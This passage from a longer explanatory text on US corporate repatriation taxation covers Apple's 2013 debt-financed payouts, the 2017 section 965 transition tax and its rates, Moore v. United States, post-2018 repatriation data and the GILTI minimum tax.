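Apple wanted to pay its shareholders far more than a chain of 45-day loans could finance. In April 2013 it raised its planned dividends and share repurchases to $100 billion by the end of 2015, including payments already made, and said it planned to borrow (Apple 2013). Its foreign subsidiaries held about $102 billion of its $145 billion in cash and securities. On April 30 it sold $17 billion of bonds, the largest corporate bond sale on record at the time, according to Treasury & Risk's *Apple Raises $17 Billion in Bond Market* (2013).

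The table lists the amounts and rates from Apple's *Final Pricing Term Sheet* (2013). The total interest comes from iClarified's *Apple Avoided $9.2 Billion in Taxes By Taking on Debt* (2013). The interest on the floating-rate bonds is that total minus the fixed payments.

| Bonds | Amount | Interest rate | Interest per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due 2016 | $1.5 billion | 0.45% | $7 million |
| Due 2018 | $4 billion | 1.00% | $40 million |
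| Due 2023 | $5.5 billion | 2.40% | $132 million |
| Due 2043 | $3 billion | 3.85% | $116 million |
| Floating rate, due 2016 and 2018 | $3 billion | Slightly above a bank lending benchmark | About $14 million |
| Total | $17 billion | | About $308 million |

The rating agency Moody's estimated that Apple avoided $9.2 billion of tax by borrowing. To pay shareholders $17 billion from its foreign cash, Apple would have had to repatriate about $26.2 billion and pay 35 percent of it in tax. This assumes no credit for foreign tax. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy calculated an average tax of 29 cents per dollar for all companies, and at that rate the bill would have been about $7 billion.

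Apple had only postponed this tax. If it later repatriated foreign cash to repay the $17 billion it owed bondholders, it would owe the tax then. Meanwhile, waiting cost Apple $308 million a year in interest, less whatever the $26.2 billion earned abroad. Apple would break even if that money earned about 1.2 percent a year. Tax does not change this figure much, since Apple could deduct the interest it paid at about the same rate at which it owed tax on the interest it earned.

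On the day of the sale, five-year Treasury bonds yielded 0.68 percent and ten-year bonds 1.67 percent. If Apple's subsidiaries had put the $26.2 billion into ten-year Treasuries, they would have earned about $435 million a year, more than the interest on all the new bonds. Gerald Granovsky of Moody's called the decision "a no-brainer" in terms of corporate finance theory.

Investors lent $17 billion to Apple, one of the safest companies in the world, and Apple paid the money to its shareholders. Its offshore subsidiaries kept their cash and lent to US borrowers by buying dollar securities. In effect, Apple had used the bond market to move cash from its subsidiaries to the parent, for a fee, without a taxable dividend.

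Tax was probably the main reason for the borrowing, although companies often borrow to buy back shares even when they have no cash abroad. AFP's *Apple raises record $17 bn in bond sale* (2013) reported that Apple had decided, because of tax, to borrow rather than bring the money home. Apple's later behavior fits this explanation. After Congress changed the law in December 2017, Apple sold no bonds until September 2019, though it bought back more shares than before, according to S&P Global.

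Few companies could borrow as cheaply as Apple, which had the second-highest credit rating from both Moody's and Standard & Poor's. A company with a weak rating might have paid several times as much interest, or found no lenders.

### Foreign acquisitions

Companies could also spend the money abroad. HP put about $4 billion of its foreign funds toward buying the British software company Autonomy. John Chambers, Cisco's chief executive, said in 2011 that the company used its overseas cash to buy companies and build plants abroad, though he also said, "I badly want to bring that money back". If the tax led companies to make worse investments abroad than they would have made at home with the same money, shareholders bore a cost beyond the taxes the companies paid.

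Hanlon, Lester and Verdi (2014), in *The Effect of Repatriation Tax Costs on U.S. Multinational Investment*, looked for this cost in 6,831 cash acquisitions that US multinationals announced between 1988 and 2004, of which 1,097 were foreign. They ended the sample before companies could make much use of the 2004 holiday. Few companies disclosed their foreign cash, so the researchers estimated how much tax each would owe if it repatriated its foreign profits:

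Repatriation tax cost = (foreign pretax profit × US tax rate – foreign tax) ÷ total assets

Foley and colleagues had earlier shown that companies with higher repatriation tax costs held more cash abroad. Hanlon and colleagues also used confidential government surveys to predict how much foreign cash each company held because of the tax, and got similar results.

In an average year, 4.5 percent of the companies made a foreign acquisition. A company whose repatriation tax cost was one standard deviation higher was 0.23 percentage points more likely to make one, an increase of about 5 percent. The study found no statistically significant effect on domestic acquisitions, and the researchers took this contrast as evidence that locked-out cash pushed companies to buy abroad. The contrast is weaker than it looks because the domestic estimate was larger in percentage points, at 0.33, though it was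 less precise and small relative to the 20.6 percent of companies that made a domestic acquisition each year.

Hanlon and colleagues then measured how the buyer's share price moved, relative to the market, in the five days around each announcement. Buyers gained an average of 0.59 percent on foreign deals and 1.27 percent on domestic ones. For foreign deals, a one-standard-deviation increase in repatriation tax cost was associated with a return 0.32 percentage points lower, a loss of about $5 million on a typical deal. They describe these acquisitions as "value decreasing" and suggest that managers with idle cash bought companies to enlarge their own businesses.

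These buyers mostly made less profitable purchases rather than bad ones, since a 0.32-point reduction still leaves the average foreign acquisition with a small gain. The researchers note that investors may have expected better deals from companies with so much cash. The results are not statistically significant in the small sample of companies with government data on their foreign cash, which includes only 287 foreign deals.

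Companies with lightly taxed foreign profits may also have had more reason to expand abroad regardless of the repatriation tax. Hanlon and colleagues controlled for foreign sales, size and growth, and examined acquisitions after the 2004 holiday. In 2005, companies became less likely to buy foreign businesses and more likely to buy domestic ones, as the theory predicts, but the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.09).

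Even if trapped cash did lead firms to overpay for foreign businesses, the losses were small. A loss of $5 million on each of the 1,097 foreign deals would total about $5.5 billion over 17 years. The stockpile was much larger by 2012, and the losses could have grown with it. But the tax on repatriated profits does not by itself explain why a company would overpay, since its subsidiary could have bought Treasury bonds instead. Part of the loss came from managers' choices about how to use cash that shareholders could not easily demand.

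### A price that varied between companies

Companies paid no repatriation tax when they used offshore cash to hold US securities or lend to unrelated US borrowers. They faced a cost only when the parent itself wanted to spend the money, and that cost depended on the company's circumstances. Apple paid interest that it could largely recover from its foreign investments, while HP used its two subsidiaries. A company with a poor credit rating and no such arrangement faced the full repatriation tax, which may be why Faulkender and Petersen found that only companies short of funds invested more after the 2004 holiday.

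Accounting was part of what discouraged companies from bringing cash home. In the survey by Graham and colleagues, 60 percent of tax executives said their companies would consider bringing more cash home, and paying the tax, if they had to report the tax expense whether or not they repatriated. A company that used loans or bonds instead could keep declaring its foreign earnings indefinitely reinvested, and so avoid reporting the expense.

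Several of the companies that campaigned hardest for a second holiday, including Apple and Microsoft, could already borrow at some of the lowest interest rates, so a holiday was worth more to them as a tax cut than as a source of cash. At the 5.25 percent holiday rate, Apple would have owed at most $0.9 billion in tax to bring home $17 billion, instead of up to $9.2 billion without a holiday, and it would have had no debt to repay.

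## The 2017 law that taxed the whole stockpile

By the time the Win America Campaign suspended its lobbying in 2012, Dave Camp had already proposed an alternative to a holiday, a deemed repatriation that would tax accumulated foreign earnings whether or not companies brought them home. Leaders of both parties took up the idea over the next five years, and the law Congress passed in December 2017 taxed earnings held in cash at 15.5 percent and the rest at 8 percent.

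### From a voluntary holiday to a compulsory tax

Camp's Tax Reform Act of 2014 would have charged 8.75 percent on earnings that foreign subsidiaries held as cash and 3.5 percent on earnings they had invested in factories and other assets. Thomas Barthold explained how this would work at a June 2015 hearing, recorded in the House Ways and Means Committee's *Repatriation of Foreign Earnings as a Source of Funding* (2017). A company would add its untaxed foreign earnings since 1986 to its income, deduct 75 percent of the cash part and 90 percent of the rest, and pay the normal 35 percent on what was left. It could then bring home later foreign profits almost free of US tax, because it could deduct 95 percent of the dividends its foreign subsidiaries paid.

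The Joint Committee estimated that Camp's tax would raise $170 billion through 2023. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Double Counting* says this was a gain because the United States would probably never have taxed much of this money otherwise. Camp assigned $126.5 billion of it to the Highway Trust Fund, the federal account that pays for roads and public transit, which was running short. The Tax Policy Center says all the revenue would go to the fund, but the budget group's figures put the share at about three-quarters.

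Supporters of a voluntary holiday also wanted to use the revenue for the highway fund. Citizens for Tax Justice compared the two approaches in 2015 and observed that lawmakers had once promoted holidays as economic stimulus but now presented them as a way to pay for roads. That year, Senators Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, and Barbara Boxer, who had co-sponsored the failed 2009 amendment, proposed a voluntary holiday at 6.5 percent. Shapiro and Mathur (2015), who studied the plan for the Washington think tank NDN, called the Joint Committee's forecasts of large revenue losses a major obstacle to any such bill.

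President Obama's February 2015 budget proposed a compulsory one-time tax of 14 percent on all accumulated foreign earnings, with no lower rate for factories. It would have raised about $238 billion, half the cost of a six-year, $478 billion public works program, according to the Daily Herald's *Some highlights of Obama's 2016 spending plan*. The budget also proposed a 19 percent tax on future foreign profits, with a credit for tax paid abroad. PBS reported that the 14 percent tax would be due immediately, but Barthold told the hearing that companies could pay over five years.

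Other members of Congress tied the same tax directly to construction. A House bill introduced in the U.S. Congress (2015) combined a deemed repatriation with a new American Infrastructure Fund and sent the remaining revenue to highways. It also gave Congress 18 months to reform international tax and included a fallback reform. A similar bill in the previous Congress would have placed the deemed repatriation in section 965 of the tax code, which had contained the 2004 holiday. The 2017 law placed its deemed repatriation in the same section.

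At the hearing, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, David Reichert, and its senior Democrat, Richard Neal, both opposed using foreign earnings just to cover the shortfall in the highway fund. Reichert said that a compulsory tax without wider reform would be a tax increase that foreign competitors did not have to pay. Neal worried that with another holiday "we will never get tax reform". Curtis Dubay of the Heritage Foundation told the subcommittee that a deemed repatriation made sense only as part of a move to a territorial system.

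By the 2016 election, Republicans had settled on this combination. House Republicans published a tax plan that June with Camp's rates of 8.75 and 3.5 percent and a territorial system for future profits. Donald Trump campaigned on a one-time tax of 10 percent. Neither proposal made the tax optional.

### The terms of the tax

The rewritten section 965 of the Internal Revenue Code used the Subpart F rules, which already taxed US shareholders on certain foreign income before they received it. For one year, it counted a foreign company's accumulated untaxed earnings as Subpart F income, so US shareholders had to report their share.

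The tax covered profits that foreign companies had earned since 1986 while under US ownership, except profits the United States had already taxed. It applied to foreign companies that US shareholders controlled and to others in which a US corporation owned at least 10 percent. Companies measured the earnings on both November 2, 2017, the day the House bill came out, and December 31, 2017, and used the larger figure, so they couldn't shrink the total after reading the bill. They could subtract accumulated losses, so if one subsidiary had earned $10 billion and another had lost $2 billion, the parent reported $8 billion.

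The company then divided the total into cash and everything else. The definition of cash was broad. Besides bank balances, it included:

- customers' unpaid bills, minus the subsidiary's own unpaid bills
- government bonds, commercial paper and certificates of deposit
- publicly traded shares and other assets with an established market
- foreign currency and any debt due within a year

Companies could not escape the higher rate by quickly buying a factory. For subsidiaries whose tax years matched the calendar year, the parent had to use either their total cash at the end of 2017 or the average of their totals at the ends of 2015 and 2016, whichever was higher. Cash from any source counted, including money the parent had put into a subsidiary, up to the amount of the taxable earnings.

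The law produced the two rates through deductions, as Camp's bill had. A company deducted 55.7 percent of the cash part and paid the 35 percent corporate rate on the remaining 44.3 percent, for an effective rate of 15.5 percent. It deducted 77.1 percent of the part held in other assets, for an effective rate of 8 percent.

Congress cut foreign tax credits by the same percentages, so a company could use only 44.3 percent of the credit on its cash earnings and 22.9 percent on the rest. Without this cut, a company that had paid 16 percent tax abroad would have owed nothing. The company in the $100 example had paid $20 abroad and would normally owe $15 on repatriation. Under the 2017 law it owed $6.64 if the subsidiary held the money as cash and $3.43 if it did not. Every company therefore paid the same fraction of its normal repatriation tax, 44 percent on cash and 23 percent on other assets,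 compared with 15 percent under the 2004 holiday.

A company could pay the tax over eight years without interest. It owed 8 percent of the bill in each of the first five years, then 15, 20 and 25 percent. If it missed a payment, went out of business or sold nearly all its assets, the whole balance usually came due. If it moved its legal home abroad within ten years, it owed 35 percent of the amount it had deducted, which canceled the discount.

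The section did not require a reinvestment plan or limit how companies used the money. Once the parent had reported the earnings, it could bring them home at any time without paying federal income tax on them again.

### A company with $10 billion abroad

Suppose a company has $10 billion of accumulated foreign earnings, $6 billion of it in cash, and has paid no foreign tax. The calculation is:

| | Earnings | Deduction | Taxable | Tax at 35% |
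|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $6 billion | $3.34 billion | $2.66 billion | $0.93 billion |
| Other assets | $4 billion | $3.09 billion | $0.91 billion | $0.32 billion |
| Total | $10 billion | $6.43 billion | $3.57 billion | $1.25 billion |

Bringing everything home under the old rules would have cost $3.5 billion, so the company saves $2.25 billion, or 64 percent. The percentage saved is the same if the company has paid some foreign tax, as long as it paid less than the US rate. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy calculated an average normal tax of 29 cents per dollar. At that rate, full repatriation would have cost $2.9 billion, and the new tax would be about $1 billion.

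The company pays $100 million a year for five years, then $188 million, $250 million and $313 million. If it can earn 3 percent a year on the money until each payment is due, the payments are worth about $1.1 billion when the first is made. The delay lowers the effective rate from 12.5 percent to about 11 percent.

The company would have owed $3.5 billion only if it had repatriated everything, including the $4 billion it had put into factories. Realistically, it might have brought home only the cash and paid $2.1 billion in tax. In that case it still saves $850 million, but $320 million of its new bill is a tax on factories it never intended to sell.

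### Bargaining over the rates

Kevin Brady, who had sponsored the 2011 holiday bill, introduced the tax bill in November 2017 as chairman of the Ways and Means Committee. His first version charged 12 percent on cash and 5 percent on other assets, and the version the House passed two weeks later charged 14 and 7 percent. The Senate Finance Committee started with 10 and 5 percent. These rose to 14.5 and 7.5 percent before the full Senate voted, and the final compromise set higher rates than either chamber's bill.

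The table applies each set of rates to the company with $10 billion abroad, ignoring foreign tax:

| Proposal | Rate on cash | Rate on other assets | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp, 2014, and House Republicans, 2016 | 8.75% | 3.5% | $0.67 billion |
| Obama, 2015 | 14% | 14% | $1.4 billion |
| Paul and Boxer, 2015 (voluntary) | 6.5% | 6.5% | $0.39 billion if only the cash came home |
| Trump campaign, 2016 | 10% | 10% | $1 billion |
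| Senate committee, 2017 | 10% | 5% | $0.8 billion |
| House bill, 2017 | 14% | 7% | $1.12 billion |
| Senate bill, 2017 | 14.5% | 7.5% | $1.17 billion |
| Final law | 15.5% | 8% | $1.25 billion |

Lobbying disclosures don't show which companies fought these increases, because they don't record what a client asked for. Interest had widened by the 2015 hearing, which drew written statements from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the National Retail Federation and the American Chemistry Council, as well as road builders, makers of traffic safety equipment and a cycling group. In 2011 the multinationals had mostly been asking for a tax cut that other people opposed, but by 2015 they also had to deal with people who wanted to spend the money raised.

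The rates rose because Republicans needed more revenue to offset the bill's tax cuts. Under the budget resolution, they could pass the bill with a simple majority in the Senate only if it added no more than $1.5 trillion to deficits over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (2017) put the final cost at $1,455 billion. Without the tax on foreign earnings, it would have been about $1,794 billion.

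The Senate's increase roughly paid for a tax cut in the same set of amendments. The Joint Committee on Taxation's (2017) yearly estimates for the change to 14.5 and 7.5 percent add up to about $113 billion. The tax cut, a larger deduction for owners of pass-through businesses, who pay tax on the profits through their own returns, cost $114 billion.

The definition of cash mattered to companies because each $1 billion they could classify as something else saved them $75 million in tax. Judging by the final text, they won little on this point. The law counts customers' unpaid bills as cash, though a company can't spend them, and lets the Treasury ignore any transaction a company made mainly to reduce its cash.

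Companies did much better on later profits. Under Camp's bill they would still have paid tax on 5 percent of the dividends from their foreign subsidiaries. The final law generally let them deduct the whole amount, though it added a new minimum tax on some foreign income. The top corporate rate also fell from 35 to 21 percent. For a company expecting decades of foreign profits, the exemption could easily be worth more than a one-time rate a few points lower, which may help explain why businesses kept supporting the bill despite the increases.

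### Why a discount now scored as a gain

In 2011 the Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that a second holiday would cost $78.7 billion. Its *Estimated Budget Effects of the Conference Agreement for H.R. 1* (2017) shows the deemed repatriation raising $338.8 billion. Both measures taxed old foreign profits at much less than the normal rate, but the holiday was optional and the 2017 tax was mandatory.

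In Barthold's 2011 example, a company would owe $25 in tax on a $100 dividend normally and $4 under a holiday. Under the 2017 tax, it would owe about $11 if the subsidiary held cash and $6 if the subsidiary held other assets.

| Without a new law, the $100 would have | 2011 holiday | 2017 tax, cash | 2017 tax, other assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed abroad for the decade | +$4 if the company used the holiday, otherwise $0 | +$11 | +$6 |
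| Come home during the decade | –$21 | –$14 | –$19 |

Unlike a holiday, a compulsory tax also reaches the money companies would have left abroad. It raises revenue over the decade as long as companies would otherwise have brought home less than 44 percent of their cash and 23 percent of their other earnings. In 2011 the committee expected $200 billion to come home over about ten years, roughly 14 percent of the $1.4 trillion companies were thought to hold.

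The law also removed the expectation of further holidays, which had probably accounted for much of the 2011 cost. Companies could now bring future profits home without the old repatriation tax, so they no longer had a reason to wait for Congress to cut it. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Repatriation Tax Holiday Would Lose Revenue And Is a Proven Policy Failure* had distinguished a holiday from the Camp and Obama plans in the same way, describing the plans as transitions to a reformed system.

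The transition tax's $338.8 billion overstates the law's net gain from changing the tax on foreign profits, because the Joint Committee listed the exemption for foreign dividends separately, at a cost of $223.6 billion. Together the two provisions raise $115.2 billion. If the committee estimated the provisions in the order it listed them, as is usual, the cost of the exemption already includes the loss of the tax that companies would have paid on old profits under the old rules. Almost all of the transition tax then counts as new revenue, because without it companies could have brought the whole stockpile home tax-free.

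Even that gain is temporary, because Congress used eight years of payments on past profits to help finance a permanent change. The committee expected the transition tax to raise $78.6 billion in 2018 and $64.4 billion in 2025, and then to lose $9.4 billion in 2027, when the exemption would cost $25.8 billion.

The estimate also looks high for a stockpile of $2.6 trillion. If $1 trillion of that was cash and securities, as York reports for the end of 2017, the two rates would yield about $283 billion even before foreign tax credits. The committee must have expected more than $2.6 trillion in earnings, or expected companies to report much more as cash. The rule counting unpaid bills as cash would have raised the cash total.

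### A tax cut or a tax increase

The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy had estimated that companies would owe about $752 billion in tax on repatriation, so the law's $338.8 billion tax forgave more than half of that bill. Under the "new view" of dividends, delaying repatriation does not reduce the present value of the tax, which supports counting the full $752 billion.

But this assumes that companies would eventually have paid the full rate. Many planned not to, strong companies such as Apple could borrow instead of bringing cash home, and all had reason to hope for another holiday. If they had brought home 14 percent of the stockpile, the share the committee expected in 2011, at the same tax per dollar, the Treasury would have collected only about $90 billion over the decade. By that measure, the law nearly quadrupled the tax collected on old profits.

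This makes the law a tax increase over ten years, though perhaps not over thirty. Pfizer repatriated $34 billion in 2009, which shows that companies sometimes paid the full rate when they needed the money. The longer the old system lasted, the more companies would have needed to do the same, unless Congress passed another tax holiday first.

The tax also affected companies differently. Technology companies with large offshore deposits had to pay a tax they had mostly avoided, but they could now spend the cash at home. A manufacturer with its foreign profits in plants and equipment paid 8 percent and got little in return, because it did not have those profits in cash to bring home. Reichert had warned at the 2015 hearing that people often overlooked this part of the tax. The accounting firm RSM notes that many people viewed the 2017 change as favorable overall, even though it made some tax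 due sooner.

In a 2015 report, the Joint Committee concluded that a one-time tax on past earnings would raise revenue more efficiently than higher taxes on future earnings, according to Steptoe's *JCT Releases Report on the Taxation of Repatriated Foreign Earnings* (2015). The usual reason is that companies can't change what they have already earned. This also weakens the case for a low rate. The new exemption freed companies to move their money whether the one-time rate was 15.5 percent or 35 percent, so the discount gave them no further reason to invest in the United States.

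The practical arguments for some discount support a lower rate on earnings invested in factories, or time to pay, better than they support cutting the rate on cash by more than half. A company with most of its earnings in factories might have struggled to pay 35 percent, and companies had made their plans under a law that let them defer the tax indefinitely.

### Moore v. United States

The tax also reached individuals. Charles and Kathleen Moore had invested $40,000 in KisanKraft, an Indian company that supplies tools to small farmers, and owned 13 percent of it. The company reinvested its profits and never paid them a dividend, but the 2017 law added about $15,000 to their tax bill, according to Howe in *Court upholds Trump-era corporate tax on foreign earnings*. They sued for a refund.

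The US Constitution requires Congress to divide direct taxes among the states by population, which would be unworkable for most taxes. The Sixteenth Amendment exempts income taxes from this rule. The Moores argued that they had no income because they had not received any of KisanKraft's profits. In legal terms, a gain is realized when the owner receives it, for example through a dividend or a sale. The government argued that the amendment does not require realization.

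On June 20, 2024, the Supreme Court upheld the tax 7–2 without deciding whether the Constitution requires realization. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, pointed out that KisanKraft itself had realized the income by selling its products, so the question was whether Congress could attribute a company's undistributed income to its shareholders and tax them on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Declines to Decide Whether Sixteenth Amendment Requires "Realization" to Tax Income* (2024) explains that the majority relied on Congress's long practice of doing so, with partnerships and, since 1962, under Subpart F.

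The Moores had accepted that Subpart F was constitutional, and Kavanaugh found no meaningful difference between it and the 2017 tax. He wrote that their argument "could render vast swaths of the Internal Revenue Code unconstitutional". He limited the ruling to cases in which Congress taxes the shareholders instead of the company, and did not decide whether Congress can tax wealth or the rising value of property.

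Four justices thought the Constitution requires realization. Amy Coney Barrett, joined by Samuel Alito, voted to uphold the tax only because the Moores had conceded that Subpart F is constitutional. She warned that Congress's power to attribute a company's income to its shareholders depends on their relationship to that income. Clarence Thomas, joined by Neil Gorsuch, dissented and called the majority's attribution doctrine "an unsupported invention".

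The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the decision disappointing and objected that the tax treated 30 years of a company's profits as the income of shareholders who might have bought their shares only recently. Barrett's concern applies more strongly to people like the Moores than to the multinationals that owed most of the tax, because a 13 percent shareholder usually can't make a company pay a dividend, while a parent company can order one from a subsidiary it controls.

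## What happened to the money after 2017

The 2017 tax was due whether or not companies moved their money, so from January 2018 they had little tax reason to leave it abroad. They repatriated $294.9 billion in the first quarter of 2018 and $169.5 billion in the second, compared with $34.9 billion in the second quarter of 2017, according to Treasury & Risk (2018). President Trump had said, without naming a source, that he expected more than $4 trillion to return.

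### How much came home

The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has raised its total for foreign earnings repatriated in 2018 with each revision. In March 2019 it reported nearly $665 billion, according to EY's *US multinational enterprises repatriated a record $665 billion of foreign earnings* (2019). By that August the figure was $777 billion. *U.S. Corporations' Repatriation of Offshore Profits* (Smolyansky, Suarez and Tabova, 2019) compares that amount with offshore cash of about $1 trillion. BEA's *Direct Investment by Country and Industry for 2023* (2024) put the 2018 total at $853.4 billion, the most in any year.

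Even the highest figure is about a fifth of what Trump predicted and a third of the $2.6 trillion stockpile, though it equals about 85 percent of the offshore cash. But much of what companies brought home could have come from new profits they earned abroad in 2018. The table compares dividends with profits, using national accounts data from *Dividends paid in cash or assets, IRS* and quarterly figures from *Primary Income Receipts*, both published on FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

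| Year | Dividends from abroad, minus dividends paid abroad | Income from direct investment abroad | Dividends as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $186 billion | $467 billion | 40% |
| 2017 | $210 billion | $561 billion | 37% |
| 2018 | $901 billion | $585 billion | 154% |
| 2019 | $479 billion | $587 billion | 82% |
| 2020 | $325 billion | $493 billion | 66% |
| 2021 | $342 billion | $587 billion | 58% |
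| 2022 | $383 billion | $612 billion | 63% |

The dividend and income series don't match exactly, since the income figures include some interest, but they give a reasonable picture. In 2018 dividends exceeded income by about $316 billion, or $270 billion using BEA's dividend figure of $853.4 billion. By this measure companies drew down only 10 to 12 percent of the stockpile. From 2019 onward they again brought home less than they earned abroad. Between 2018 and 2022, dividends totaled about $2.4 trillion and income about $2.9 trillion, so profits held abroad grew even though the repatriation tax had gone.

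Companies seem to have kept much of the stockpile abroad for reasons other than waiting for a tax cut. Their total direct investment abroad fell by only $62.3 billion in 2018, to $5.95 trillion (BEA 2019). Between 2020 and 2024 they reinvested another $1.3 trillion of profits abroad, according to the yearly figures in FRED's *Current receipts from the rest of the world*. Their total direct investment abroad was $7.14 trillion at the end of 2025, according to BEA's *Direct Investment by Country and Industry, 2025* (2026).

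The tax affected how much companies brought home each year. They repatriated about 40 percent of their foreign income before the 2017 law and about 60 percent in 2021 and 2022.

The money came disproportionately from places where companies had held low-taxed profits. Treasury & Risk (2019) reported that $231 billion of the 2018 total came from Bermuda and $138.8 billion from the Netherlands. Together they supplied nearly half. Ireland was third, but BEA withheld the amount for confidentiality.

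Repatriations fell from $346.4 billion in 2022 to $285.3 billion in 2023, according to BEA's *Direct Investment by Country and Industry, 2023* (2024). BEA discontinued its dividend tables in July 2025, according to *Direct Investment by Country and Industry, 2024* (2025). Subtracting the profits companies reinvested abroad from what they earned there still gives an estimate of later repatriations. This method gives $302 billion for 2021 and $343 billion for 2022, close to BEA's totals. Its 2023 estimate of $381 billion is much higher than BEA's, perhaps because BEA has since revised its data.

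The method gives about $326 billion for 2024 and about $430 billion for the first nine months of 2025, including $173 billion in the second quarter, when companies reinvested almost nothing abroad. A broader series, which also counts dividends that ordinary investors receive on foreign shares, peaked in the same quarter at an annual rate of $1,044 billion. It had fallen to $725 billion by the first quarter of 2026, according to FRED. The 2025 surge therefore looks temporary. The repatriation tax cannot explain it, since Congress abolished that tax more than seven years earlier.

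### What the largest holders did with the cash

Smolyansky and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, studied the 15 non-financial companies with the most cash abroad, which held about 80 percent of all offshore cash. They compared these companies with the other non-financial companies in the S&P 500 before and after the law.

Share buybacks changed the most. The 15 companies spent $86 billion on buybacks in 2017 and $231 billion in 2018, while their dividends to shareholders barely changed. Other companies also bought back more shares, but their increase was much smaller relative to their assets.

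In an earlier version of the study, which covered only the first quarter of 2018, Smolyansky and colleagues found that buybacks by the 15 companies had already jumped to $55 billion, from $23 billion the quarter before. The largest holder of offshore cash, almost certainly Apple, accounted for 41 percent of the $55 billion.

Debt fell by $84 billion over the year at the 15 companies, while it rose by $157 billion at the others. But the 15 had so much debt that the reduction only lowered it from about 32 to 30 percent of their assets.

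Investment, meaning capital spending plus research, rose by 25 percent at the 15 companies and by 10 percent at the others. The economists had found no obvious jump in the first quarter of 2018. They are cautious about the full-year increase because investment at the 15 companies had already been growing faster than at other companies for several years. They also point out that companies this large probably had little trouble raising money before 2018.

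Investment at the 15 companies rose by roughly $50 billion, assuming total assets of around $2.2 trillion, a total inferred from the economists' figures for securities sales. If they had raised investment by only 10 percent, as other companies did, the increase would have been about $20 billion. Released cash could therefore explain perhaps $30 billion of the increase, though some of that reflects the earlier trend, while buybacks rose by $145 billion.

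The 15 companies still had about three-quarters of their original cash holdings at the end of 2018. Offshore cash made up about 80 percent of their total cash, so they must have had around $1 trillion in all to begin with. In 2018 they sold about $115 billion more securities than they bought, and their cash and short-term investments fell by $110 billion.

Most of the offshore cash was already in US securities, so repatriation only moved it from a subsidiary to its parent company. Many parent companies had nothing more profitable to do with it.

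The $225 billion reduction in cash and securities nearly equals the $231 billion that the 15 companies spent on buybacks. The economists warn against concluding that this cash paid for the buybacks, since money is fungible and the companies had other income and expenses. Buybacks rose more at companies with large offshore holdings than at companies with little offshore, which is better evidence that offshore cash funded them.

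### Separating released cash from the other tax cuts

The same law cut the corporate tax rate and let companies deduct the full cost of most equipment at once instead of over several years. Both changes gave companies more money after tax. They also made new US projects more profitable, which access to old foreign profits does not do.

The comparison with other S&P 500 companies removes part of this problem, because those companies got the rate cut and the faster write-offs too. But the largest holders of offshore cash earned much of their profit abroad, so the lower rate on US profits probably gave them less extra cash, relative to their size, than it gave domestic companies. If so, released offshore cash is a likelier explanation than the rate cut for why the largest holders' buybacks grew so much more.

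The comparison is less useful for investment because the companies with the most offshore cash were mainly in technology and health care, and the lower rate and the write-offs could have affected a software company very differently from a railroad. Smolyansky and colleagues say their study does not measure the wider effects of tax reform. They also leave open the possibility that shareholders invested the buyback money in other companies that were expanding.

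Claims that the law raised investment usually concern the whole package. ACT (2025), the business coalition that publicized Brennan's study of the 2004 holiday, says the law raised domestic investment by "as much as 20 percent for the average company". That may be a fair estimate of the law's effect, but the increase cannot be attributed to repatriation, because companies with no foreign subsidiaries also got the lower rate and the write-offs.

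The evidence from 2018 rests on a weaker comparison than the evidence from the 2004 holiday. Researchers who studied the holiday had hundreds of companies to compare and few other tax changes to allow for. The Federal Reserve study compares averages for 15 companies in a single year, without controlling for differences in growth or industry. But chance is an unlikely explanation for the jump in buybacks, given its size and timing, and most researchers found that buybacks also rose in 2005.

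Japan and the United Kingdom are useful comparisons because they changed how they taxed foreign dividends without cutting the corporate rate as much as the United States did. Both had taxed dividends from foreign subsidiaries, with a credit for foreign tax, and both exempted most of them in 2009. Neither required companies to pay a one-time tax on past profits.

Researchers found that companies held less cash and paid more to shareholders after the two reforms, with no clear rise in domestic investment. The reforms took effect during a global recession, when companies were already changing their investment and cash plans, so it is hard to tell why investment did not clearly rise. The higher payouts are stronger evidence of the reforms' effect, because companies usually conserve cash in a recession.

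### What replaced deferral

The 2017 law's exemption for foreign dividends would on its own have given companies a strong reason to move profits to tax havens, because they could have brought the money home untaxed. Congress therefore added a minimum tax on foreign profits, known as GILTI (global intangible low-taxed income).

Arnon (2023), in *Did Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017 Increase Revenue*, explains how it worked. A company added a portion of its subsidiaries' profits to its own income each year, deducted half, and paid the 21 percent corporate rate on the rest. It could subtract 80 percent of the foreign tax it had paid on those profits:

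US tax = 21% × 50% × foreign profit – 80% × foreign tax

On $100 of profit taxed at $5 abroad, the company owed $10.50 minus $4, or $6.50. It owed nothing if the foreign tax was at least $13.13. A company with factories abroad usually owed less, because the law exempted a basic return on their value.

The deduction was due to fall from 50 to 37.5 percent in 2026. Under the 2025 tax law it fell only to 40 percent, and companies can now subtract 90 percent of their foreign tax. The 2025 law also ended the exemption for a return on factories. The table shows the tax on $100 of foreign profit, ignoring that exemption:

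| Foreign tax on $100 | Before 2018, if repatriated | 2018–2025 | From 2026, as first planned | From 2026, under the 2025 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $35.00 | $10.50 | $13.13 | $12.60 |
| $5 | $30.00 | $6.50 | $9.13 | $8.10 |
| $20 | $15.00 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Companies pay this tax in the year they earn the profit, wherever they keep the money, so it gives them no reason to delay bringing the money home. Stockpiles of profit not yet taxed by the United States can no longer grow as large as they did.

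The new system has brought in about as much as the old one. Arnon estimates that, not including the one-time tax, US companies owed about $29 billion on their subsidiaries' foreign income in both 2016 and 2018. They owed $34 billion in 2019 and $25 billion in 2020, when the pandemic cut profits. These figures exclude a new deduction for companies that export from the United States, which offset much of the tax.

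Arnon also found that dividends on US tax returns had fallen by half since before the law, which seems to contradict BEA's figures. The figures probably differ because BEA counts subsidiaries' payouts of profits that the United States has already taxed, under the one-time tax or the minimum tax, while parent companies generally don't report those payouts as taxable dividends.

The same difference complicates Arnon's account of 2017. Dividends on tax returns fell by more than $50 billion that year, and he attributes the drop to companies waiting for the lower rates. But in the national accounts, dividends from abroad rose by 13 percent. Although companies had good reason to wait, part of the drop on tax returns may reflect how they reported the payments.

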